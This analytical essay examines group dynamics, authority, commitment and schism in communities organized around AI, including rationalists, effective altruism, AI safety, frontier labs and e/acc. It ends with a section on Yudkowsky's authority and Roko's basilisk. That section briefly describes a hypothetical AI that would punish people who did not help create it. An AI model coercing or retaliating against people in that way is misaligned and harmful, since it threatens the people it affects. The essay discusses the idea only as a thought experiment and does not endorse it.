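# Group Dynamics and Insularity in Communities Organized Around AI Outcomes

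## The communities and the question

Several communities have formed around the expectation that artificial intelligence (AI) will soon determine humanity's future. Some work to prevent a catastrophe, possibly even human extinction, while others want the technology to arrive sooner. Their members often share a vocabulary, employers and donors, and sometimes houses. Journalists, former members and scholars of religion have all compared them to sects, usually as an insult, but the comparison can also be a research question. Sociologists have studied young religious groups for more than half a century and know a fair amount about how such groups build authority, keep members and split. Does that knowledge apply to these AI communities, and if so, what should an outsider conclude about their claims?

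### Five communities

The rationalist community grew around the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, and LessWrong, the forum he founded to help people reason better. The community was an early source of the worry that a machine more intelligent than people might pursue goals nobody intended. Most people who identify with it do little more than read. A smaller number go to meetups, and a core of members, many in Berkeley, California, also find friends, partners, housemates and jobs through the community.

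Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good through donations or careers. Its best-known commitment is a pledge to give away at least a tenth of one's income. AI is one of its several causes. Ballan reports in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that about 70% of some 1,850 respondents to the movement's 2024 survey rated AI risks a top or near-top priority, and about the same share said so of global health and poverty. Engagement with the movement was the strongest predictor of a respondent's priorities. Highly engaged people rated AI higher, while less engaged people leaned towards poverty and climate change. The movement may persuade the people who stay in it, or people who already worry about AI may be more likely to stay. The survey does not distinguish between these explanations. The Centre for Effective Altruism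 (CEA) reported that 25% more people engaged with its programs in 2025, and it is preparing a bigger recruitment push from 2027.

The AI safety field consists of the researchers, nonprofits, funders and laboratory teams working to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. About 1,000 people worked full time at its dedicated organizations in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Much of the field developed outside universities, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that in avoiding academia's problems, these researchers may also have lost some of its strengths.

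The frontier laboratories are the companies that train the most capable AI systems, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many of their thousands of employees have no tie to any of the other groups. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began online in 2022. Its adherents believe that AI and technology in general should advance as fast as possible. The name is a play on effective altruism, which they oppose.

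The first four overlap heavily. A student might discover LessWrong at nineteen, take the giving pledge at twenty-one and join a laboratory's safety team at twenty-four without feeling that they had changed communities. Leaders overlap too, and Isaac Barnes May, a scholar of law and religion, traces some of their ties in Canopy Forum's *AI Regulation and the Risk of Ideological Capture*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was an early signatory of the pledge. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, long one of the main funders of effective altruism, and now works at Anthropic. He is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who has denied that the company is connected to the movement. One member of the OpenAI board that briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023 was a leader in effective altruism. Some critics treat all these currents as a single bundle of ideologies,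 which they call TESCREAL. That category is too broad for studying how groups behave, because the groups differ so widely in what they ask of people and in what they can do.

The communities differ first in how much they require of members. Anyone can join e/acc by adding the label to a social media profile, and leave by deleting it. Reading LessWrong takes an evening. The pledge commits people to giving a tenth of their income for the rest of their working lives, though it isn't legally enforceable. A live-in group can ask for a member's savings, sleep and friendships. Some participants are paid, which people don't usually expect of a sect. May reports that Open Philanthropy paid undergraduate leaders of student groups up to $80,000 a year.

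Ranking these groups by power gives a different order from ranking them by how much they demand of their members. A house of a dozen people may take over its members' lives completely and affect almost nobody outside, while a laboratory that expects long hours and discretion from its staff could affect everyone through an error of judgment. So a finding about one of these groups does not apply to another merely because the same people have belonged to both.

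### The sociologists' terms, and the word they avoid

A new religious movement is a young religious group outside the established traditions. *The Not-So-New Religious Movements* (Barker, 2014) defines it more precisely as a religion whose members are mostly first-generation, meaning converts rather than children of members. The AI communities are mostly first-generation, but whether they are religions depends on the definition of religion. Most of their members, who tend to be atheists, would say they are not. Barker broadly defines religion as whatever answers questions of ultimate concern, such as the purpose of life, and points out that the Raelians, a UFO movement, call themselves an atheistic religion. The label matters little here, since this literature's list of things to look for is useful either way.

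The first of these is charisma, which the sociologist Max Weber defined as authority that rests on followers' belief in a leader's exceptional gifts. Rules and tradition do not bind a charismatic leader, so Barker concludes that such a leader answers to nobody, except perhaps God, and can change course without warning. A schism is a split in which part of a group leaves and forms a rival, usually claiming to be truer to the original purpose. Methodism began as a sect within Christianity in much this way. Insularity is the degree to which members work, talk, live and check their beliefs mainly with one another. Barker also finds that first-generation converts tend to be more zealous than people born into a faith, that they often draw a sharp line between "them" and "us", and that outsiders commonly meet them with suspicion. These are tendencies, since on Barker's account almost any generalization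 about new religions has an exception, and no activity is typical of new religions but not of old ones.

Newspapers would call many of these groups cults, but most scholars would not. Thomas and Graham-Hyde (2024), in *The C Word*, observe that scholars do not agree on what the word means. Some speakers use it for a controlling environment, others for strange beliefs or a theology they dislike. Barker objects that if "cult" already means a group that exploits its members, then calling a group a cult assumes what an investigator was supposed to find out. Thomas and Graham-Hyde insist that avoiding the word does not endorse any group, and they accept that the word is useful to survivors of abuse who need a name for what happened to them.

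"High-demand group" is the common substitute for "cult". It means a group, religious or not, that asks for a large share of its members' time, money, relationships and loyalty. In *A Cult by Any Other Name*, Laycock (2024) traces the phrase to a 1972 book on why conservative churches were growing, which used it as an ideal type, a deliberately simplified model for comparing real cases. By 1979 anti-cult campaigners were using it as a more persuasive synonym for "cult", and Laycock argues that it now makes the old prejudice sound like expertise. His warning is fair, and the term is useful only if whoever applies it also says what the group demanded, and of whom.

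### The cultic milieu

Sociologists once had a technical sense of "cult" that was almost the reverse of the popular one. From the 1930s they used it for small, loose, short-lived groups of people with unorthodox private beliefs. In 1972 Colin Campbell, who wrote the "Cult" entry in the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society*, proposed that such groups kept arising from a cultic milieu, which is the whole loose public in a society that is drawn to rejected knowledge, together with its magazines, lectures and informal meetings. Campbell's examples ran from spiritualism and faith healing to alien intelligences and lost civilizations. The public holds together because its members read and hear the same things and share an attitude that sociologists call seekership, in which a person moves from one teaching to the next and counts each move as progress. Particular groups die quickly, but the milieu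 absorbs what is left of them and produces new ones. Campbell therefore proposed, in a passage quoted by Lewis (2013), studying the milieu instead of the individual cult.

The idea fits the early history of the AI communities fairly well. Mailing lists, blogs and conferences on life extension, freezing the dead for later revival and machine superintelligence formed such a shared circuit. Small groups with intense self-improvement programs later formed and dissolved within it, and their members moved on to the next group. The idea now fits less well, because Campbell's milieu defines itself partly by its awareness of being deviant, and a worry that heads of government discuss is hardly rejected knowledge. But the model still explains how people and ideas can stay around after their group dissolves, which a list of organizations would not show.

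### Bubbles and echo chambers

Insularity comes in two forms that call for different remedies. Nguyen (2018), in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, describes an epistemic bubble as a network that leaves out relevant voices, often by accident. Nguyen's example is a person whose whole social circle consists of intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics. This person would learn everything about new opera and avant-garde art but might miss both developments in rap and the country's slide into fascism, because the network doesn't cover them.

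Members of an echo chamber hear outsiders but have learned to distrust them. Nguyen defines an echo chamber as a community that gives insiders far more credence than outsiders and requires members to share certain core beliefs, including reasons for that distrust. Nguyen's example, taken from the communication scholars Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella, is the audience of the American talk-radio host Rush Limbaugh. Limbaugh attacked the mainstream media as a whole, supplied a private vocabulary, and explained in advance why anyone who disagreed must be acting in bad faith. New information can burst a bubble, but it may strengthen an echo chamber because insiders have already predicted the hostile article or the dismissive professor.

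Both bubbles and echo chambers could form around AI. Safety researchers who never read labor economists, because none post on the forums they use, would be in a bubble. If they came to believe that anyone who doubts the danger is ignorant or paid by an AI laboratory, they would be starting to form an echo chamber. Accelerationists who believe that everyone who voices a fear is seeking power over the industry would be in an echo chamber too.

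The two are harder to tell apart from outside than the definitions suggest. In the effective altruism survey, people who gave AI risks a high priority were less inclined to defer to mainstream experts. An echo chamber would produce that correlation, but so would a group that had examined the experts' reasoning and found it weak.

Nguyen's further point, that agreement is weak evidence when people were selected for agreeing, applies to both forms and may be the most useful for judging a community's forecasts. If someone who believes the Paleo diet is best picks trusted advisers because they believe it too, the advisers' unanimity should count for very little, even if each of them reached the belief alone, because the selection guaranteed it. Similarly, when people in a field hire, fund and befriend others partly for taking AI risk seriously, the field's members will agree that AI risk is serious.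 They may well be right, but their agreement should not count as that many independent observations.

### AI as an apocalypse

Scholars of religion noticed the AI communities early. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) compared popular science books on robotics with early Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world, and found the same three elements in both: alienation from the present world, longing for a perfect new one, and the transformation of human beings into purified bodies fit to live there. In the robotics books, the new world was virtual and the purified body was a mind copied into a machine. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) argued that these hopes descend from the religious culture around the books' authors. The paper used Japan as a contrast, where Buddhist and Shinto ideas shaped a less apocalyptic picture of robots.

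Geraci's main texts were by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who thought the outcome of AI was inevitable and good. People in AI safety believe the outcome is undecided and may be terrible, so Geraci's thesis describes the field's predecessors and some of its rivals better than it describes the field itself.

The anthropologist Beth Singler studied both moods by attending a small transhumanist conference in Britain and reading LessWrong. Singler called the conference a case of existential hope and LessWrong a case of existential despair. The main example of despair was Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about an AI that punishes those who failed to help create it. In both places Singler found the kind of call to action that prophecy traditionally carries. When Singler remarked at the conference that the organizers' search for an ultimate ground of morality sounded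 rather like talk about God, they strongly denied it. Neither Singler nor Geraci set out to show that the predictions were false, and Geraci says outright that they matter for public life whether or not they are plausible.

### From how a group behaves to whether it is right

Others have been less careful. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) matches warnings about superintelligence to the stages of a traditional apocalypse, from a fallen world through tribulation to paradise, and notes that people have publicly predicted the end of the world more than 200 times. Thelot concludes that the resemblance makes the warnings "of less concern in the making of policy". This does not follow, because a warning about a real asteroid would fit the same template, with scientists as the savior. The failed predictions do support some general suspicion of people who announce the end, but most of those people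 expected God to act and offered no mechanism that anyone could examine. The list also could not include a correct prediction of human extinction, because no one would have survived to record it.

May's version is more measured. May argues that effective altruism and rationalism count as religions in law under a three-part test from a 1979 American court case, which considers whether a belief system addresses ultimate concerns, is comprehensive, and has outward signs such as ritual or clergy. May grants that the third part fits them least well, and concludes that policymakers should listen to them as they would to Quakers on war, with interest and an awareness of where the advice comes from. The stronger part of the argument, which doesn't depend on calling them religions, is May's worry that the experts on AI risk cite one another, run the conferences, staff the university centers and sit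 on the boards, so a minister who consults five of them in effect gets one opinion. Nguyen makes the same point about the Paleo diet, and it would apply equally to a circle of bankers.

Suppose an outsider gives some claim about AI a 10% chance of being true, then learns that a community of clever people believes it. If such people would come to believe the claim 90% of the time when it is true and 30% of the time when it is false, their belief is three times as likely if the claim is true, and the outsider should go up to 25%. Suppose the outsider then learns that the community is insular, defers to a founder and drives out doubters, so that it would have believed the claim 85% of the time even if it were false. The community's belief is then almost no evidence for the claim. The outsider should return to about 10.5%, not zero, because bad group dynamics cancel the weight of the group's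 testimony but not the claim's other support.

The outsider's 10% may itself rest on arguments that reached them through the community, which passed on the good ones and dropped the objections, so those arguments deserve some discount too. But a stranger can check an argument, unlike a reputation, and the result doesn't depend on who first made it. Likewise, showing that accelerationists flatter one another and mock their critics would not make AI any more dangerous.

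The group dynamics of these communities are worth studying because few people can check the arguments about AI for themselves, and no experiment will settle in advance whether a future system causes a catastrophe. Ministers, donors and students choosing a career have to rely on someone else's judgment, and one of the few things they can observe about a community's judgment is how it treats disagreement.

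The sample they can observe is skewed, though. The cases that follow range from small live-in groups to frontier laboratories and a whole research field, and all are documented in court filings, former members' accounts, forum archives or news investigations. Groups in which nothing went wrong leave far fewer records. Barker describes the same distortion in the public picture of new religions, which a few mass deaths have shaped. Inform, the British charity that gathers information on such groups, has more than 4,500 religious organizations on file, most of which have never made the news. Members also select what reflects well on their group, while opponents select the worst. Documented cases can therefore show that a failure is possible and how it happened, but not how common it is. Estimating that would require a count of ordinary group houses and uneventful research teams, which nobody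 has yet made.

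## What research on religious movements found about authority, commitment and splits

Sociologists have quantitative data on some older groups. They compared communes that lasted with communes that collapsed, and they followed people who attended a recruiting workshop to see how many became members. Several of their findings conflict, and one of the best known is based on only thirty cases. Much of this work draws on Max Weber's theory of why people obey an extraordinary leader, which is not quantitative.

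### Authority that followers grant

Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, described three grounds on which people accept orders. They obey an official because written rules give the office its powers, a hereditary chief because custom demands it, and a charismatic leader because they believe in the leader's gifts, which need not be real. Weber's examples of charismatic leaders included Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, though Weber allowed that Smith may have been a sophisticated swindler.

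Followers therefore grant this authority, though they believe they have a duty to recognize the leader's gift. Weber observed that no prophet ever thought the gift depended on the crowd's opinion. *Charisma disenchanted* (2013), a close reading of Weber and his critics, goes further, arguing that charisma is a social status that comes more from the followers' recognition than from any magnetism in the leader. If that is right, an investigator should watch the followers. A shy person who writes long essays can have charisma in this sense if readers wait for that person's verdict before forming their own.

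Followers also grant this authority conditionally. They keep looking for a sign that the leader deserves it, which in the earliest cases was a miracle. A leader who is unsuccessful for long, and especially one who brings the followers no benefit, will probably lose their obedience. One of Weber's examples is the emperor of China, whose subjects read floods, droughts and unlucky events in the sky as evidence that he lacked the necessary virtue. He had to do public penance and sometimes had to abdicate. An intellectual leader needs other proofs, such as a forecast that comes true, an argument that no critic can answer, or a stream of gifted recruits. Some of these test the leader much better than others, and gifted recruits are a weak test because they show only that gifted people find the leader persuasive.

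Weber found that such a leader has disciples where a government would have officials. The leader calls them because they seem to have gifts of their own, and steps in whenever they seem unequal to a task. They have no salary, no career ladder and no fixed area of responsibility. The leader makes each judgment afresh, in the spirit of Jesus's "It is written ..., but I say unto you ...". This lets a small group move fast and drop a bad tradition overnight. But when two people claim the same gift, no court or vote can decide between them. The followers will hold that one is right and the other has done wrong, and the rivals have to fight it out.

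### From a founder to an organization

Weber thought that pure charisma could exist only at the beginning of a movement. A few enthusiasts will live on gifts and share everything, but most disciples eventually want a family, a secure position and a steady income, and they want to earn it from the work they already believe in. Weber argued that the movement will fall apart unless they can. So they create paid posts, training and entrance tests, and the founder's personal authority passes into offices, texts and rules. Weber called this process routinization. The inner circle has an even stronger interest in it than ordinary followers do, because its members' whole position depends on the movement. Unlike a successor chosen by the staff, a living founder can still refuse to use entrance tests and admit anyone who seems gifted.

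When a founder is gone, followers need a successor. Weber listed six ways to settle who it will be, each of which moves some trust from a person to a procedure. Followers can search for someone with the right marks, as Tibetan Buddhists search for the child who will be the next Dalai Lama. They can draw lots or consult an oracle. The founder can name an heir, or the inner circle can. Everyone can agree that the founder's gift runs in the family. Or a ritual can transfer the gift, so that every consecrated priest has it, whatever the priest's character.

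Weber mentions a long line of conflicts over authority that comes from an office rather than the person holding it, from the Donatists, a dissenting church in Roman North Africa, to the Puritans. These conflicts arose because many believers could not accept that an unworthy priest had any authority. Routinization can therefore keep a movement alive but also give members a reason to leave, since those who miss the early fervor can accuse the salaried officials of having lost it.

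Weber based this on wide reading in history, not on a sample, and warned that pure cases rarely occur. A research institute may have a revered founder, a board and a payroll, and its staff may defer to the founder on research topics and to the board on spending. It is therefore useful to find out which decisions only the founder can make.

### Kanter's thirty communes

The sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter compared 30 nineteenth-century American communes to learn what held a community together when its members could leave. She called a commune successful if it lasted at least 25 years, a common sociological figure for a generation. Nine did, including the Shakers, Oneida and Amana, and Brook Farm and New Harmony were among the 21 that did not. In *Commitment and Social Organization*, Kanter (1968) divided commitment into three kinds and named two processes that produce each.

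Continuance commitment is a member's judgment that they are better off staying than leaving. Sacrifice strengthens it, because people tend to value what they have given things up for. The Shakers, for example, gave up sex. Investment gives members a stake they would lose by leaving. A recruit who signs over all their property on joining, with no right to a refund, has a strong reason to make the community work.

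Cohesion commitment is attachment to the other members, and renunciation weakens the ties that compete with it. The Kirkus review of *Commitment and Community*, the 1972 book that expanded Kanter's study, gives strict regulation of outside contacts as an example. Ties inside the community can also compete, and the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society cites Kanter's finding that the nuclear family is usually weak or missing where communal ideology is strong. Communion then builds the bond with the whole group through ceremonies and shared work and meals.

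Control commitment means accepting the group's rules as one's own. Through mortification, members give up some of their private self-regard. At Oneida, in New York State, members sat in silence while others listed their faults, a practice the community called mutual criticism. Through surrender, which the book renamed transcendence, members tie their judgment to something greater than themselves. Amana's members took direction from "instruments", people through whom they believed God spoke.

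Communes that lasted generally used these practices more than communes that failed. Armies, monasteries and medical schools use milder versions of most of them, so finding one in a research group is not evidence of abuse. The number of practices a group uses at once matters more, as does whether a member can refuse one and stay.

Kanter also looked at the communes of the 1960s and 1970s. According to the podcast Talking About Organizations' summary of that part of the book, in *Commitment and Community*, retreat communes, whose members mainly wanted to escape society, tended to break up. Service communes stayed in touch with society, tried to fix its problems and chose members carefully, and they kept people much longer. Most groups organized around AI resemble the service type, since they exist to change what happens outside them.

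### What survival leaves out

*Measuring Success in Intentional Communities* (Rubin, Willis and Ludwig, 2019) collects the main weaknesses, some of them serious, that later scholars found in Kanter's study. The anthropologist Jonathan Andelson objected that Kanter counted practices without measuring their strength, and that she coded a community as celibate if it had practiced celibacy at any point in its history. A commune that lasts sixty years has far more time to try celibacy than one that collapses after two, so this coding alone could produce some of the link between demanding practices and long life.

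Bader, Mencken and Parker note in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (2006) that all nine communes in Kanter's sample that lasted 25 years were religious, so these successes cannot show whether the practices or the shared faith kept them going. The sociologist John Hall reanalyzed the data in 1988 and found two separate paths to commitment, one through a common ethnic background and the other through a shared belief in otherworldly powers.

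Others reject survival as the measure of success. In the Foundation for Intentional Community's *The Value of Community* (2017), Deborah Altus points to the influence of New Harmony, the reformer Robert Owen's settlement, on public education, public libraries and the movements for workers' and women's rights, although it lasted only from 1825 to 1827 and counts as a failure if judged by survival. Altus also interviewed people who had lived in communes in the 1960s and 1970s, and found that how long they had stayed had little to do with how fondly they felt about it. One traveled many miles to talk about a group he had belonged to for a few weeks. People who travel miles for an interview are not a fair sample of former members, but they show that a short-lived group can matter a great deal to someone.

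The objection is strongest for groups with a purpose outside themselves. A safety organization that closes after its ideas have spread through the laboratories may have done its job, while another may last for decades by protecting its members from bad news. Survival is still useful as a measure because observers can apply it the same way everywhere.

Rubin and colleagues surveyed 215 existing communities, usually through one representative each, and scored satisfaction with the community's decision-making from one to ten. The number of commitment mechanisms made no detectable difference to satisfaction. Communities without a leader, whose members had an equal say, scored about 0.9 points higher after the researchers allowed for other factors. This higher score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the scale asked whether decision-making was fair and involved everyone, which is close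 to asking whether the community was egalitarian. The finding about commitment mechanisms is more useful, since it suggests that practices that bind people to a group do not by themselves make it well run. But it mainly covers mild demands, because only a handful of these communities required members to hand over all their property or give up alcohol.

### Why strict groups can attract people

In papers from the early 1990s, the economist Laurence Iannaccone explained the appeal of demanding groups by treating a church as a club whose members produce what they consume. The quality of a congregation's singing, friendship and help in hard times depends on what its members put in. People who take the benefits and contribute little, whom economists call free riders, lower that quality for everyone else. An odd and burdensome rule about dress, diet or outside company produces nothing itself, but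 it can drive free riders away because it is hardest on half-hearted members, who have more of their lives outside the group.

In a hypothetical group of ten, five members put in ten hours a week and five put in two. The average is six hours, which gives each member 6 points of benefit. All ten stay, because each could get only 4 points from another pastime. The group then forbids its members to socialize with outsiders. The rule takes 2 points from each committed member but 7 from each half-hearted one, which puts the half-hearted below zero, so they leave. The average rises to ten hours, and the committed members now get 10 points minus 2, or 8. They are better off than before, even though the rule itself has no direct benefit. The half-hearted have no reason to return, because even at 10 points the group would give them at most 3 after the rule's effect, less than the 4 they can get elsewhere.

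Suppose the leader concludes that strictness works and adds a second rule, which takes another 3 points from the committed members. No free riders remain, so the rule brings no benefit to offset the loss. The members now have 5 points, less than the 6 they had with no rules, but they stay because they would have only 4 if they left. A third rule brings them down to 3, so they leave too. Outsiders can easily miss the middle stage, when people are worse off under a group's demands than they would be without them but still have good reason to stay.

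The model also affects how much to trust such a group's beliefs. A rule that screens out half-hearted members will probably screen out many doubters too. The people who remain will agree with one another more, but their agreement will be weaker evidence, for the reason Nguyen gives about hand-picked advisers.

Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, tested whether groups that demand more of their members last longer. They drew on a related theory that demanding rituals and taboos serve as hard-to-fake signals of loyalty. They collected data on the requirements that 83 nineteenth-century American communes imposed on members, such as uniform clothing, abstention from alcohol and limits on communication with outsiders. Religious communes with more of these requirements lasted longer, but the number of requirements made no such difference in secular communes.

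An older argument by the sociologists Rodney Stark and William Sims Bainbridge may explain the contrast. They argued that religious communes promise their main reward in the next life, where members can't verify it, while secular communes have to show members that their lives are better now. Most AI communities describe themselves as secular, so Sosis and Bressler's finding gives their leaders no reason to think that heavier demands will keep members. But their promise doesn't fit neatly into either category. It concerns this world, but a future that nobody can check yet, and it can fail publicly once someone gives it a date.

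The survival advantage of religious communes may be smaller than it once seemed. Among 143 communes from 1776 to 1900, 63% of the religious ones and 17% of the secular ones survived for ten years. Bader and colleagues followed 454 modern communes from 1995 to 2000 and found a much narrower gap, with 86% of the religious communes and 78% of the secular ones surviving. The gap was no longer statistically significant after they controlled for size, age, land ownership and several other factors. Joining fees and income sharing had no significant effect, but communes that owned their land had about two and a half times the odds of surviving.

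Their data cover only five years and come from a directory that left out violent groups and those that stopped members from leaving. Controlling for age may also hide part of religion's effect, if faith is the reason some communes lasted. The result on land is still useful, because the literature concentrates on rituals and prophets, and sometimes the important fact about a group is who owns its property.

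### Who joins and who stays

In the 1970s, newspapers and worried parents explained recruitment to new religions as brainwashing, meaning techniques that an ordinary person could not resist. Their chief example was the Unification Church of the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon, whose members the press called Moonies. Eileen Barker tested this explanation in *The Making of a Moonie* (1984) by finding out what happened to people who attended the church's workshops. About 90% of the more than 1,000 people who attended a residential workshop in the London area in 1979 did not join, and most of those who joined left within two years.

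These numbers are strong evidence against brainwashing, since an irresistible and irreversible technique would not fail nine times in ten or wear off. They are still compatible with considerable ordinary pressure. They also come from a single church in one country, whose members could leave and return to an outside life. The situation is different in a small household where one person is a member's landlord, employer and counselor. A member who left could lose housing, work and counseling at once, and may stay for that reason without anyone having controlled their mind.

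Friendship explains much of the rest. After observing an early American branch of the same church, John Lofland and Rodney Stark proposed in 1965 that people convert when their ties to members come to outweigh their ties to everyone else. Bader and colleagues cite a study of communes by the sociologist Benjamin Zablocki, in which the best single predictor of leaving was how little love a person received from the other members. A student who moves to Berkeley for a job in AI safety, and whose new friends all work in the field, may come to share its views partly because of those friendships. This can happen without anyone manipulating the student, but the student's new views would still be less independent than they feel.

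### When groups split

Friendships also show where a group is likely to split. The clearest demonstration comes from a university karate club whose instructor and president quarreled over the price of lessons in the early 1970s. During the dispute, the anthropologist Wayne Zachary recorded which of the club's 34 members saw one another outside lessons. He then looked for the line that separated the two leaders by cutting the fewest and weakest ties. When the club split, that line correctly predicted which side 33 of the 34 members took. The exception was a weak supporter of the president who followed the instructor because the black belt test was three weeks away. Stark and Bainbridge argued that religious groups also split along existing gaps in their members' friendships.

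A group of friends also needs a grievance to split over. In a 1971 paper on the sociology of schism, John Wilson pointed to the charge that the parent body has departed from the movement's original values. Weber's remarks on rival claimants imply that members of a movement still run on charisma have no accepted procedure for settling such a charge. An organization with votes and appeals can settle more disputes, but its salaries and compromises make the charge easier to believe.

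Schisms are much less common than grievances because a faction needs the means to survive on its own. In the karate club, the dissidents had the one person who could teach karate. A church faction needs a preacher, a building and enough households to pay for both. In a 1988 study of schisms in American Protestant denominations from 1890 to 1980, Robert Liebman, John Sutton and Robert Wuthnow found that large denominations were more likely to split than small ones. This is consistent with the need for resources, since a minority in a large denomination may be big enough to support itself. Discontented people who lack the means to form their own group tend to leave one at a time or stay and keep quiet.

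These studies cover very different groups, and none offers a way to predict when a group will split. For AI organizations, they suggest watching for a second leader whom colleagues trust, a circle of staff who are closer to one another than to the rest, and a funder willing to pay for a rival organization.

### Signs to look for in the cases

Outsiders can check for signs of much of what this research measured. None of the signs below proves harm, since a contented monastery would show several of them. A following that only reads and listens, which Stark and Bainbridge called an audience cult, would show hardly any. Violence depends on further conditions that other researchers have studied.

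- Whose word ends an argument, and whether anyone has overruled the founder and kept their place.
- What members accept as proof of a leader's ability, and what they did after a conspicuous failure.
- Whether a board, written rules or a successor could run the group without its founder.
- What people give up to join, and what they would lose by leaving, whether savings, housing, salary, friends or the freedom to speak.
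- How far members' friends, partners, housemates and colleagues are the same people.
- Whether members confess or face criticism in front of others, and whether the leader does too.
- How many newcomers leave, and how the group treats them afterwards.
- Whether a discontented faction has its own circle of friends, its own claim to the original purpose and the money to set up elsewhere.

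## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and LessWrong: a founder's authority

In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit now based in Berkeley, California, but he does not run it. Malo Bourgon is its chief executive and Nate Soares is its president. A separate organization runs LessWrong. Yudkowsky has no power to hire, pay or dismiss most of his readers. Any authority he has over the rationalist community is the kind that Weber thought followers grant, and members disagree about how much he has.

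### What the essays promised

In the late 2000s Yudkowsky wrote for Overcoming Bias, a group blog about cognitive biases, and in 2009 he spun off LessWrong as a forum for applying what the blog discussed. His essays from those years, which became known as the Sequences, cover quantum physics, ethics, the theory of knowledge and how to change one's mind. In *Rat Traps*, Han calls them the community's foundational texts. Han enjoyed reading them but never joined the community, and found something "occultic" about them despite their scientific language.

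*My Childhood Role Model* (Yudkowsky, 2008) illustrates the method. It places the village idiot and Einstein, who have nearly the same brain, almost together on a scale of intelligence that includes other kinds of mind, with the chimpanzee much further off. People usually picture a scale that runs only from the village idiot to Einstein. A reader who accepts the wider scale learns something about perspective and also takes in a premise of the case for worrying about AI, because a machine climbing that scale could pass the whole human range in one short stretch.

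The essays also implicitly offered a reward. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Brennan describes the offer as a promise that someone has worked out an art of thinking better, and that whoever learns it can become brilliant, successful and happy and join the small elite that will shape humanity's future. Brennan, a rationalist, doesn't believe any of this. Brennan writes that newcomers find ordinary people whose mental techniques they could have learned from an introductory statistics course and a good therapy workbook. Several of the ten people Brennan interviewed said the Sequences supply the raw material for a cult.

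Brennan also thinks that many of these newcomers want a trustworthy authority to perfect their thinking and assign them a part in saving the world. That demand existed whether or not Yudkowsky wished to meet it. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a closely linked organization that teaches reasoning techniques at workshops, met some of it in a fairly sober way. It tried most new techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each and dropped those that didn't seem to help.

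Yudkowsky saw some of the danger himself. He titled one essay "Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult", and in another, "Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs", he described how a group can grow more extreme as its doubters leave. His readers therefore knew more than most people about what might go wrong, but that didn't guarantee they would apply this knowledge to their own community.

### How far his authority reaches

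Han's evidence for a following comes mostly from how rationalist bloggers write. They share a glossary ("updating", "inferential distance", "legibility"), draw on the same few books, cite one another and produce pious commentary on the Sequences. Many have copied Yudkowsky's habit of reasoning out loud at great length. The closed circle of citation is a better sign of insularity than the slang, which proves little because surgeons and sailors have slang too.

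Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, offers more direct evidence of deference. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021), she recalls disagreeing with the view that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can match people at most mental work, was coming soon. Someone in the community told her that she must then think she was better at "meta-rationality" than Yudkowsky. Taylor adds that Yudkowsky would strongly reject this argument. This fits Weber's theory rather well, since the deference came from a follower and went against the leader's own teaching.

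Taylor also recalls Anna Salamon, then the head of CFAR, objecting that a critic was causing a MIRI colleague to "downvote Eliezer in his head". Taylor understood Salamon to be worried that people who disagreed about their leaders would find it harder to act. Years later, Salamon said she had been concerned about bias, because the critic prompted only downvotes. Another former MIRI researcher remembers a staff joke about how much the chance of success would drop if a bus hit a given colleague. The drop was largest for Yudkowsky, but smaller than the combined drop for a couple of the others.

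The evidence on the other side is at least as good. Brennan reports that Yudkowsky has kept his distance from community building since the first rationalist group house, surrounds himself with people who disagree with him, and discourages social isolation. Han prefers the word "fandom" to "cult", and names the blogger Scott Alexander, not Yudkowsky, as the father figure whose approval everyone craves. Readers also criticize Yudkowsky on his own forum more bluntly than disciples would be likely to criticize a prophet. One commenter under *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* wrote that Yudkowsky had no good record of predicting AI progress, had mocked the neural-network approach, and had played down the importance of computing power. The commenter also recalled that Yudkowsky had expected a small group to write a self-improving program in something like a basement.

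That last criticism bears on Weber's point that followers keep looking for proof. AI came from large companies that trained neural networks with enormous computing power, so Yudkowsky was wrong about the route to powerful AI. Many of the people he had alarmed therefore studied neural networks. MIRI did not, and in 2018 it was still looking for new mathematical foundations for AI that would be easier to understand. Its best-known results, such as logical induction (a theory of how to assign probabilities to unproven mathematical statements), were of little use to engineers, and MIRI said openly that they weren't meant to be.

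The central warning survived the failed forecast, because nothing about neural networks showed that superhuman AI would be safe, and AI's rapid progress made the subject look more urgent. Readers could still take up Yudkowsky's question while rejecting his method. Some went much further than that. Han counts Anthropic's founders among those who came out of this blogging world, and Anthropic builds the kind of system that MIRI wants everyone to stop building. Yudkowsky seems to have had strong authority over which problem his readers thought mattered, less over how they tried to solve it, and almost none over where they worked. His authority was probably stronger among MIRI's own staff around 2017 than among readers in general.

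### Roko's basilisk

Yudkowsky did have formal power in one respect, because he could delete what people posted on LessWrong. In 2010 a user called Roko posted the basilisk argument there, about an imagined AI that would punish people who had known it was possible and had not helped create it. By that reasoning, just hearing of the idea could put a person at risk.

In a reply quoted in IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk*, Yudkowsky wrote, "Listen to me very closely, you idiot". He objected that only thinking in detail about such blackmail could give a superintelligence a motive to carry it out. He then deleted the post and banned the topic for several years. According to LessWrong's *Roko's Basilisk*, the ban was part of a general policy against information hazards, meaning information that could harm people if it spread. The ban backfired when outside websites noticed it and began passing the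 story on.

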